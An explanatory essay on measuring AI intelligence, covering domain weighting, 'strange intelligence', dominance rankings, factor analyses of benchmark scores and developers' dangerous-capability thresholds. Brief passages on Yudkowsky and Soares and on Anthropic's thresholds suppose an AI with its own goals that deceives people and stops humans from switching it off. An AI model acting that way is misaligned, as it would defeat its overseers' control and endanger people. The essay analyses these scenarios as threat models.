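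Most of the disagreement is therefore about the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who lists every type of task, weights each one, adds a penalty for serious weaknesses and concludes that a system's intelligence is 3.56. They argue that someone else could always build a model that is about as plausible but gives a very different result. Fourati did this in practice by averaging GPT-5's domain scores in a way that more than halved its total.

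Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that more research may not settle the weights because intelligence is a thick concept, which means that the word both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Choosing the tasks for a test therefore involves deciding what is valuable. They cite Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers who wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Other researchers consider arithmetic and factual accuracy essential, and the models of that time were still poor at both.

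"Arbitrary" may be too strong a word, though. Statisticians measure inflation by weighting goods according to how much households spend on them. They could defend other weights, such as pensioners' spending alone, but people still find the usual figure informative. A film studio could likewise weight tasks by how many hours its staff spend on them and get a reasonable score for its own purposes. But a laboratory would have no reason to adopt the same weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any one set of weights is right for everyone.

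How much this matters depends on how strongly abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. If every system that was better at science was also better at film, nearly everyone would rank the systems in the same order, however they weighted the two abilities.

### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson coined the term "strange intelligence" for the uneven abilities of AI systems. In *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel credits her with proposing to discard the familiar scale from subhuman to human to superhuman. She expects AI systems to keep combining serious deficits with superhuman skills.

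Chilson and Schwitzgebel contrast strange intelligence with familiar intelligence, which resembles our own in what a system does or how it does it. They consider a dog's intelligence more familiar to us than an octopus's. They consider an AI system's intelligence stranger than either, because AI systems did not evolve and have no biological needs. Strangeness here refers to how little a system resembles us, so a strange system can be more or less capable than a familiar one.

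Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier give a picture a ridiculous label by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that classifiers don't understand what they are labelling. But experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggested that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which people don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

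An AI system might plan a forty-day film shoot almost perfectly but send the crew to Paris, Texas, instead of Paris, France. If a human producer did this, her colleagues would doubt the rest of her plan, because people who make such mistakes usually make others. The mistake is much weaker evidence about the rest of an AI system's plan. Likewise, a high IQ test score reveals less about an AI system than about a person, because the test may not predict other abilities in a machine even if it does in humans.

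Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing conclusions from one task or a few, but they don't claim that strange errors are harmless. A studio whose crew is in the wrong country has a serious problem, whatever the error implies about intelligence. A defender of AI also can't dismiss every failure as strange, because failures across a wide variety of tasks are good evidence that a system's intelligence is not very general.

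*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that writers use "alienness" for several different properties. It cites approaches such as Legg and Hutter's, under which a radically non-human AI could still be compared with people on reasoning, planning or scientific ability.

### Rankings that survive every weighting

Suppose AI system A scores 90 in science and 40 in film, system B scores 65 and 60, and system C scores 95 and 70. Their totals depend on how much each domain counts:

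| Weight of science | Weight of film | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 65 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 62.5 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 55 | 61.5 | 77.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 60 | 70 |

Suppose system A scores 90 in science and 40 in film, while system B scores 65 in science and 60 in film. With equal weights, A beats B by 65 to 62.5. With weights of 0.3 for science and 0.7 for film, B beats A by 61.5 to 55. The totals are equal when science has a weight of 4/9, or about 0.44. A laboratory would probably give science more weight than that and choose A, while a film studio would probably give it less and choose B. Nobody can say which system is more intelligent without specifying a purpose.

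But C beats A and B whatever the weights are, because it scores higher in both domains. Its lead over A is 5*w* + 30(1 − *w*), and its lead over B is 30*w* + 10(1 − *w*). Both are positive for every *w* from 0 to 1. Economists and game theorists call this relation dominance. It gives a partial ranking, in which C is above A and B, but A and B are not ranked against each other.

Pluralism permits a ranking of this kind as long as people can compare systems within each domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could object that C has no single correct score, but no sensible choice of weights would put C below A. They accept something similar when they write that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

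Dominance also requires weaker assumptions about the tests than a weighted total does. A total treats each point on the film test as an equal step, which may not be justified. Suppose a second panel of judges ranks the three systems' films in the same order as the first panel but gives A 55 points instead of 40. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, A now beats B by 65.5 to 61.5. C still dominates both, because dominance depends only on the order within each domain.

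The drawback is that dominance, where one system leads another in every domain, becomes rarer as the number of domains grows. Suppose two systems are equally likely to lead in any given domain, and leads in different domains are independent. One system will dominate the other half the time with two domains, but only once in 512 comparisons with ten. Dominance would be much more common if systems that did better in one domain also tended to do better in others.

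Whether C dominates A also depends on how people divide the domains. C's 70 in film might be the average of 90 for choosing scripts and 50 for scheduling, while A's 40 might be the average of 20 for choosing scripts and 60 for scheduling. If these counted as separate domains, C would no longer dominate A, because A scores higher in scheduling.

### Better than humans in virtually every domain

Kelly argues that because intelligence is not a single dimension, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He points out that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no human can do. The computer scientist Ed Felten replies in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow. Playing center field in baseball requires several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but Felten says that every major league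 center fielder is vastly better at the position than he is, because they are far better at each skill.

A reader of Felten's post objected that people know the component skills of a center fielder much better than those of intelligence. This is a fair worry, since dividing film into two domains can remove C's dominance over A. The comparison is harder as a result, but still meaningful. Even Kelly's prediction that no single machine will do everything better than humans makes sense only if people can compare machines with humans across many abilities.

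Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". To apply this definition, people need a list of domains and a way to compare performance in each, but they don't need to decide how much film matters relative to science. Because of the word "virtually", they could still disagree about whether a system that surpassed humans at everything except film production would qualify, and their answers would depend on how much they cared about films.

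Someone who denies that general intelligence exists can still compare machines with humans domain by domain without contradiction. LeCun denies it, and a comment in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him as saying that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence "in all domains where humans are intelligent". Felten adds that if machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines will surpass people gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than at a single moment.

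Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it unlikely that AI will surpass humans in virtually every domain. They expect people to keep some strengths as long as human brains and AI systems have different architectures. Kelly's reason for doubt is that engineers always face trade-offs and can't optimise everything at once. Goldfeder and colleagues describe one such trade-off, called negative transfer, in which training a model on several tasks makes it worse at some of them because the tasks compete for the same capacity. They also cite AlphaFold, an AI system that greatly improved predictions of protein structure by specialising in that problem.

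These trade-offs are a good reason to expect specialised systems to beat general ones with the same resources. They are a weaker reason to expect humans to stay ahead of AI in some domains, because a general system may have far more computing power than its rivals, and people also have to divide limited time and memory among many tasks. A general AI system could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and worse than a dedicated scheduling program at planning a shoot, yet better than any human at both.

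## The view that intelligence need not be defined

Some people think that researchers and governments can deal with AI without defining intelligence. Some of them keep the word as a loose label for something obviously real, while others want to drop it and measure something more exact.

### Keeping the word without a precise definition

On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares defend using the word "intelligence" without a precise definition. They note that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. They argue that something about human brains explains the difference, and that a name for it is useful even though nobody understands it well. People also made fires long before they understood the chemistry of combustion, and a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand it.

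Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is an AI that does world-class research thousands of times faster than the best human scientists. Such a system would change the world even if it weren't "truly intelligent". People might say it isn't, perhaps because it reaches its conclusions in a very unhuman way, and on some definitions they would be right. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore use "intelligence" to mean what a system can do, above all how well it can predict and steer events, rather than the processes inside it.

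This seems right, within limits. If the system found a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the patients wouldn't care what anyone called it. But "predicting and steering" is itself a loose definition, and it is fairly close to Legg and Hutter's. The comparison with fire is also imperfect, because nearly everyone can recognize a fire without a definition, but people often disagree about whether the same AI system is intelligent.

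The argument also depends on which abilities a system has together. Being very good at research would be enough for the research system to have enormous effects. But Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a much more extreme outcome, in which machines cover the Earth with their own infrastructure and everyone dies. A system that did this would need goals of its own, resources, and a way to stop people from switching it off. If it had the scientist's abilities and none of the film producer's, it might be able to design a factory but not to get a few hundred people to build it.

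Yudkowsky and Soares list scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation and strategic planning as tasks at which AI might become superhuman, and ask what happens when AI outperforms humans in all domains. Human brains are some evidence that these abilities occur together, since the same species builds particle accelerators, writes novels and runs military campaigns. Chess programs are evidence against this, because they are superhuman at chess and useless at everything else. Defining intelligence wouldn't settle whether future AI will be more like human brains or chess programs.

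Perhaps the best reply is that a system wouldn't need every ability at the start. If it could do AI research thousands of times faster than people, it could design successors with the abilities it lacked. This is plausible for skills it can practise on a computer, such as programming. It is less plausible for skills with slow feedback, such as winning investors' trust. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up every part of research. For example, a study of ageing in mice still takes as long as the mice take to age.

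### Intelligence and power

Critics say that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains describes power instead. By that definition, the most intelligent people alive would seem to be heads of state, since a president can close a border, start a trade war or send an army abroad, and no physicist can. Joseph Stalin would also be one of the most intelligent people in history, which hardly anyone believes. Someone could redefine intelligence as skill with abstract ideas, but the people with the most of that skill are not the most powerful.

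The objection works against a careless version of the definition. A president who leaves office loses most of his power but is just as clever as before, because that power came from authority other people had given him. A fair comparison of two people's abilities would therefore put both in the same position with the same resources, just as a fair comparison of two producers would give them the same script and budget.

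Legg and Hutter's formula scores every agent in the same set of environments. Authority is part of the environment, so an agent may be a president in one, a prisoner in another and a beginner at a board game in a third. Its score depends on how well it does from each starting point. Stalin might have scored well in environments that reward ruthlessness, but his career does not show that he would have scored well overall.

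Intelligence can also contribute to power without being the same thing. Height helps in basketball, even though the tallest person in the world is not the best player. Similarly, people probably need ambition, charm, a taste for risk and a lot of luck to become heads of state, but being cleverer would usually still help a candidate who had all of these.

Ability and authority are harder to separate over a long period. Politicians get their authority partly by persuading people to trust them, and persuasion is an ability. If two people began with nothing and one was running a country thirty years later, her position would be some evidence of skill as well as luck, though how much credit she deserves depends on when the comparison starts.

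An AI system's power does not always match its intelligence. A brilliant research model with no money or internet access has very little power, while a mediocre one that a bank allows to move funds has quite a lot. Intelligence can also make a group powerful without making each member powerful. Richard Trevithick, a pioneer of the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many engineers like him became very powerful. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, so a single clever person may be the wrong comparison.

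### The US government's "super intelligence"

A government can rename AI without an agreed definition of intelligence, as the US did in September 2026. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would replace "artificial" with "the much more accurate term 'super'", as Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* reports. A week later, on September 29, he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The White House said the new name conveys what the technology can really do, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

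The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the law describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which would include a program that recommends films. The order therefore uses almost the same word as Bostrom for something much less demanding, since his definition requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed humans in virtually every domain.

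The order also gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the definition in the statute. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal by early December. On November 28, the day the proposal was due, Trump wrote that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that Trump did not say who would have to use it.

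In late September, a few days before Trump signed the order, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill has not become law. If it did, people who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

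Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that none of this changes what the machines can do. But a loose label that is good enough for a warning may not be good enough for a criminal law. A defendant would want to know which fields count, and how many of them make up "most". The second half of the bill's definition avoids that question by referring to a dangerous ability instead of intelligence, but a court would still need some way to tell whether a system had that ability.

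### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that people who test AI systems should stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They think that tests of intelligence usually rest on three assumptions:

- Generality: a good system performs well on many kinds of tasks.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks can represent the abilities that matter.
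- Realism: success on the tasks comes from a single underlying property, which is intelligence.

They keep the first and reject the other two. To show that the first can stand alone, they imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises a robot for all three sports, and it does well. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to give a robot "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports require incompatible designs.

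The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden property. It leaves open whether that property exists, because the third robot fails only by assumption. A robot with excellent balance and quick reactions might have played all three sports quite well.

Dhar and colleagues first define a model's generality as its average performance on tasks from a chosen distribution. This resembles Legg and Hutter's formula, except that the tester chooses how much each task counts instead of deriving the weights from simplicity. The problem of choosing weights therefore remains, because a laboratory and a film studio would choose different tasks.

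Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average is not enough, because one system may fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails some easy ones. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty and look at the success rate at each level. Following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo, they calculate how widely a system's successes are spread:

*S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh*

Here *h* is difficulty, *ψ(h)* is the system's success rate at that difficulty, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at. Generality is 1/*S*, so a narrower spread means a higher score. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at every level:

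| System | Tasks it completes | Average success | *S* | Generality (1/*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | All up to difficulty 5, none above | 50% | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Y | Half at every difficulty | 50% | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| Z | All of them | 100% | 9.1 | 0.11 |

X scores higher than Y, which is what Dhar and colleagues want, because X's failures are predictable. But Z scores lowest, although it can do everything X and Y can. As written, the formula makes sense only for comparing systems with similar average success, so it can't replace a measure of how capable a system is. The score also doesn't show why Y fails half the time. Y might complete every science task and no film task, or it might be equally unreliable at both.

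Their formal result concerns how many tasks to test. If a tester draws *n* tasks independently at random and averages the results, the error in estimating a model's overall performance shrinks by a factor of about √*n* compared with testing one task. For example, if a model's scores on single tasks typically lie about 20 percentage points from its true average, an average over 25 tasks would typically miss by about 4 points, and an average over 100 tasks by about 2.

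This is the ordinary statistical advantage of averaging, and it is a good reason to test many tasks. But the exact bound that Dhar and colleagues state looks too optimistic. It suggests that a tester could make the error as small as she liked by asking more questions about the same few tasks, yet a million questions about two laboratory tasks would reveal almost nothing about film production. An earlier line of their proof includes an error term that depends only on the number of tasks, but the final bound omits it. The result also requires independent tasks, and real benchmark collections contain many similar programming and mathematics problems.

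Dhar and colleagues also offer some evidence against intelligence tests. They plot models' scores on ARC-AGI alongside their scores on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, and on three more practical benchmarks. The models that do best on ARC-AGI are not consistently the best on the others. This is evidence against using ARC-AGI alone to choose a model for everyday work, but it is weaker evidence against a score that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was better than most single benchmarks at predicting the length of programming tasks that models could complete.

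An intelligence realist could accept nearly all of Dhar and colleagues' practical advice. They answer that the word "intelligence" then adds nothing useful, since a tester can record how a model performs without explaining why. That is fair if the tester cares only about tasks like the ones she sampled. If she wants to know how the model will do at a new kind of work, she needs some reason to think its performance will carry over.

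### Testing dangerous capabilities one by one

AI developers often assess danger without measuring how broad a model's abilities are. They name a specific capability that could cause great harm, describe a threshold for it, test each new model, and add safeguards when a model reaches that threshold. They can do this without deciding whether a model that can design a pathogen but can't produce a film is intelligent.

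The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers weapons and automated research but not cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a cyberattack threshold, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* summarises.

| Capability | Developer | Threshold | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | None |
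| Developing new kinds of these weapons | Anthropic | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | No test score, only rough indications of scale |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" | None |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic | The model can replace all the company's researchers, or AI research brings "double the rate of progress" | Cost within a factor of 5, or a doubling |

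The weapons thresholds rest mostly on judgement. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background, but it doesn't quantify "significant" help. For new weapons, the company has in mind harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19 and expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people have, but testers can't work out from this what score a model would need. Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testers also have to show construct validity, for instance that a model's answers to biology questions reflect an ability to help make a weapon.

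OpenAI's cyberattack threshold leaves similar questions open, such as how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, reported preliminary evidence suggesting that Astra might meet the threshold. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that it did. By then, the company was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

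Another of Anthropic's thresholds combines ability with something closer to power. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive people. A developer could keep a model below this threshold by restricting its access, without making it less capable.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most numerical. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of 5. The company also considers the threshold met if it sees or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and if automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

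Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). In an April update to the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress might not double with it.

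Even this threshold requires a lot of judgement. The doubling refers to "aggregate capabilities", so Anthropic still needs an overall measure of what its models can do, and testing capabilities one by one was largely meant to avoid needing one. Someone also has to work out how much of the speedup came from AI. McCandlish wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, ETV Bharat reports. Anthropic had already acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outsiders have limited ways to check these assessments. GovAI, an AI governance research group, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

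The policy also assumes that certain abilities arrive together. Anthropic currently tests for automated research only in AI, partly because AI research is easier to assess than other fields, and partly because faster AI research could quickly lead to all the other dangerous capabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares could make the same argument about their research system.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because the policy counts an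 expected doubling as well as an observed one.

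## Whether abilities in different domains rise together

Critics of a single scale accept that it would lose little information if all abilities rose together. If every AI system that was better at physics was also better at film production, a studio could choose a system by its physics score, even if nobody could say what that score measured. If abilities rose separately, the studio would have to test systems on film production, and a government that tracked only programming scores might miss a dangerous ability in another domain.

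### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists measure this with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one falls perfectly as the other rises. Nearly all correlations between mental tests are positive. Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explains them.

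A general factor is a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. One common way to estimate it is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the best such sum captures this share:

*share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k*

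If ten tests are unrelated, the first principal component explains 10% of the variance in standardized scores, which is one test's worth. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4, it explains 46%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%. The share also depends on the number of tests. With correlations of 0.5, it is 75% for two tests but 55% for ten, so a high percentage from a study with few tests may be weaker evidence that abilities rise together than it seems.

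The human general factor is very stable across different sets of tests. Krakauer cites research in which the general factors from independently built sets correlated above 0.95. The factor also predicts job performance, education and health. But he separates the statistical pattern, which few psychologists dispute, from the claim that a single capacity in the brain causes it. At least two other theories explain the same pattern without such a capacity.

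In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation for correlated test scores in which the mind has a very large number of small, independent processes, or "bonds", and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and two tests each draw on 500 at random. They will share about 250, half of what each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. If each test drew on only 300, they would share about 90 and correlate at about 0.3. The scores would show a general factor even though the bonds are independent.

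Han van der Maas and colleagues published the other account, mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow during childhood. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more of a mathematics lesson, for example, and reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. Each ability has its own limit, *K*, and settles at a level above it because of the help it gets. For two abilities that help each other equally, the final levels are:

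*x₁ = K₁ + M × x₂* and *x₂ = K₂ + M × x₁*

Here *M* is how strongly each ability helps the other. If *M* = 0.3, a child with a limit of 10 in both abilities ends up at 14.3 in both. A child with limits of 10 and 20 ends up at 17.6 in the first ability, even though her limit there is also 10. If the two limits vary independently from child to child, with equal variance, the final abilities correlate at 0.55.

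Correlations alone can't show which of these accounts is right, but the accounts differ on what happens when someone improves one ability. Under mutualism, learning to read better should eventually help with mathematics, whereas under Thomson's account it should help only where reading and mathematics use the same bonds.

General ability also predicts only part of what people go on to do. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 people for more than 25 years. All had scored in the top 1% for their age on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by age 13. The researchers compared each person's level (mathematics score plus verbal score) with their tilt (mathematics score minus verbal score). A child with 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal has the same level as one with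 500 in mathematics and 700 in verbal, but their tilts are +200 and −200.

Level helped predict whether people achieved anything creative. Tilt was critical for predicting the field, such as whether they earned a patent or published a novel, or whether they held a university post in science or in the humanities. This gives some support to both sides, since general and specific abilities both mattered. However, everyone in the sample was already near the top, which makes differences in level smaller and differences in tilt more visible than in the general population. Writing novels is also very different from running a film crew, and tilt may partly reflect what people like doing.

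### One factor across AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Kearns recounts an early attempt from 2023, in which Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors rather than one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest, accounted for 33% of the variation that the tests had in common. It correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so a general factor could still underlie all three.

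David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analyzed a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and a smaller one covered reading, writing and specialist knowledge. According to Krakauer, they concluded that the results supported claims about achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks were more like tests of what a person has learned than tests of reasoning about something new.

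Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed about 100 models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Three components captured about 97% of the variation in performance, and the first was a general one. Within a family of models built the same way, this general component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

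Most later work has also found one large factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the scores used in its capabilities index. The first component gives positive weight to every benchmark listed, from graduate science questions to games, and accounts for about half the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

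| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | A collection of language tests | 33% of shared variation for the largest of three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% for one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | About 100 | Standard benchmarks | 97% for three components together |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50% for the first component |
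| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Krakauer's is the highest for a single factor or component partly because he used only five tests. Few models take every test, so the data also have many gaps. Epoch AI filled the gaps with scores based on the most similar models, which may make abilities look slightly more general than they are. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that the method needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to assemble for people. It attributes the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three to studies that skipped this step. None of these analyses included a test of producing a film.

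Epoch AI's second component is small and only borderline significant. It has high weights for benchmarks on which a model acts on its own, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as typical of Claude. The five models that scored highest on the component, nicknamed "Claudiness", were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's. One of the few visible departures from general ability therefore follows the company that built the model rather than a category of ability used in psychology.

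### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer thinks AI models are becoming more specialised. On a set of four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after that, when reasoning models arrived. But the last figure is based on only four models. When he instead pooled the models, adding them one at a time, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

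He also subtracted the general component from the scores on five tests. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. The subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. His general component is close to a plain average of the five tests, so subtracting it leaves roughly the amount by which each score lies above or below the model's own average. Those amounts must add up to about zero for each model, so if they are of similar size on each test, their average correlation must be about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

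The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with writing short programs (0.53). Each pair combines two subjects, and the two mathematics tests fall in different groups. This may reflect a difference between deep reasoning and carrying out routine steps, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

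### A factor across models is not a faculty inside one

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all of them at once.

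Suppose a company trains three models and pays separately for training in science and in film, and learning about one doesn't help a model with the other. The first model scores 20 in science and 15 in film, the second 50 and 45, and the third, which has the biggest budget, 80 and 75. The correlation between science and film scores is 1. Then a rival spends its film budget on science instead and releases a model that scores 95 in science and 15 in film. The correlation across the four models drops to about 0.27, even though the first three models haven't changed.

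A study that covers models from both 2019 and 2025 will also find strong correlations, because the older models do worse on almost any test. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks' rankings of models, and warns that benchmarks with a wide range of release dates tend to give higher figures. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for those of different kinds.

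Krakauer tried to remove the effect of progress over time by comparing each model's scores with those its release date would predict. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. The general component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, compared with 90% before the adjustment, and all ten correlations stayed positive, so the general component is not just a side effect of progress over time.

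The correlation between abilities may still be a side effect of how much money is spent on each model. Correcting for release date does not remove this effect, because companies release large and small models in the same month, and a small, cheap model tends to do worse at everything. In Burnell's analysis, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size, and Ruan's general component rose with computing power. Models also learn from much the same text, and their developers track the same benchmarks, which may also make abilities rise together.

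Extra computing power may well raise a single underlying ability, so shared budgets do not show that the contingent world is the real one. A better test would be to train a model more in one domain, such as chemistry, and check whether its work in another, such as film, improves. Developers have seen some transfer of this kind, since training language models to predict ordinary text made them better at many tasks that had previously needed specialised programs. Epoch AI nonetheless counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

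Epoch AI also suggests finding an unusual benchmark that nobody has trained for and testing whether scores on it follow the general component. Even a subject as unusual as film production might not qualify, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many scripts, budgets and shooting schedules the models have been trained on.

A general score can predict well whether abilities are inherently linked or rise together only because developers pay to improve them all. In the second case, it predicts well only as long as developers keep paying for every ability. If they stopped paying to improve film work, a model's science score would predict its film work less well.

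### Physics problems and research projects

AI performance already varies a lot between different parts of scientific work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in fields ranging from fluids to gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with internet access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46 right, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34, and two models with downloadable weights got 27 and 21.

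Some of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts checked and found errors in their own solutions. Without internet access, Astra and Opus each still solved 46 of the 50 problems, which suggests they had memorised much of the physics literature. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. This breadth is extraordinary by human standards, but it is all within physics.

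The problems start after someone has already done much of a physicist's work, though, by choosing a theory, asking a good question about it and turning the question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues say that current systems are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with a related one that is easier and just as interesting. They also say that when asked for new problems, the systems dwell on details a physicist would find dull. They stress that these views come from experience and conversations, not measurement.

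Inventing a training method for AI models covers more of the job of AI research and development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The models had to find a method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

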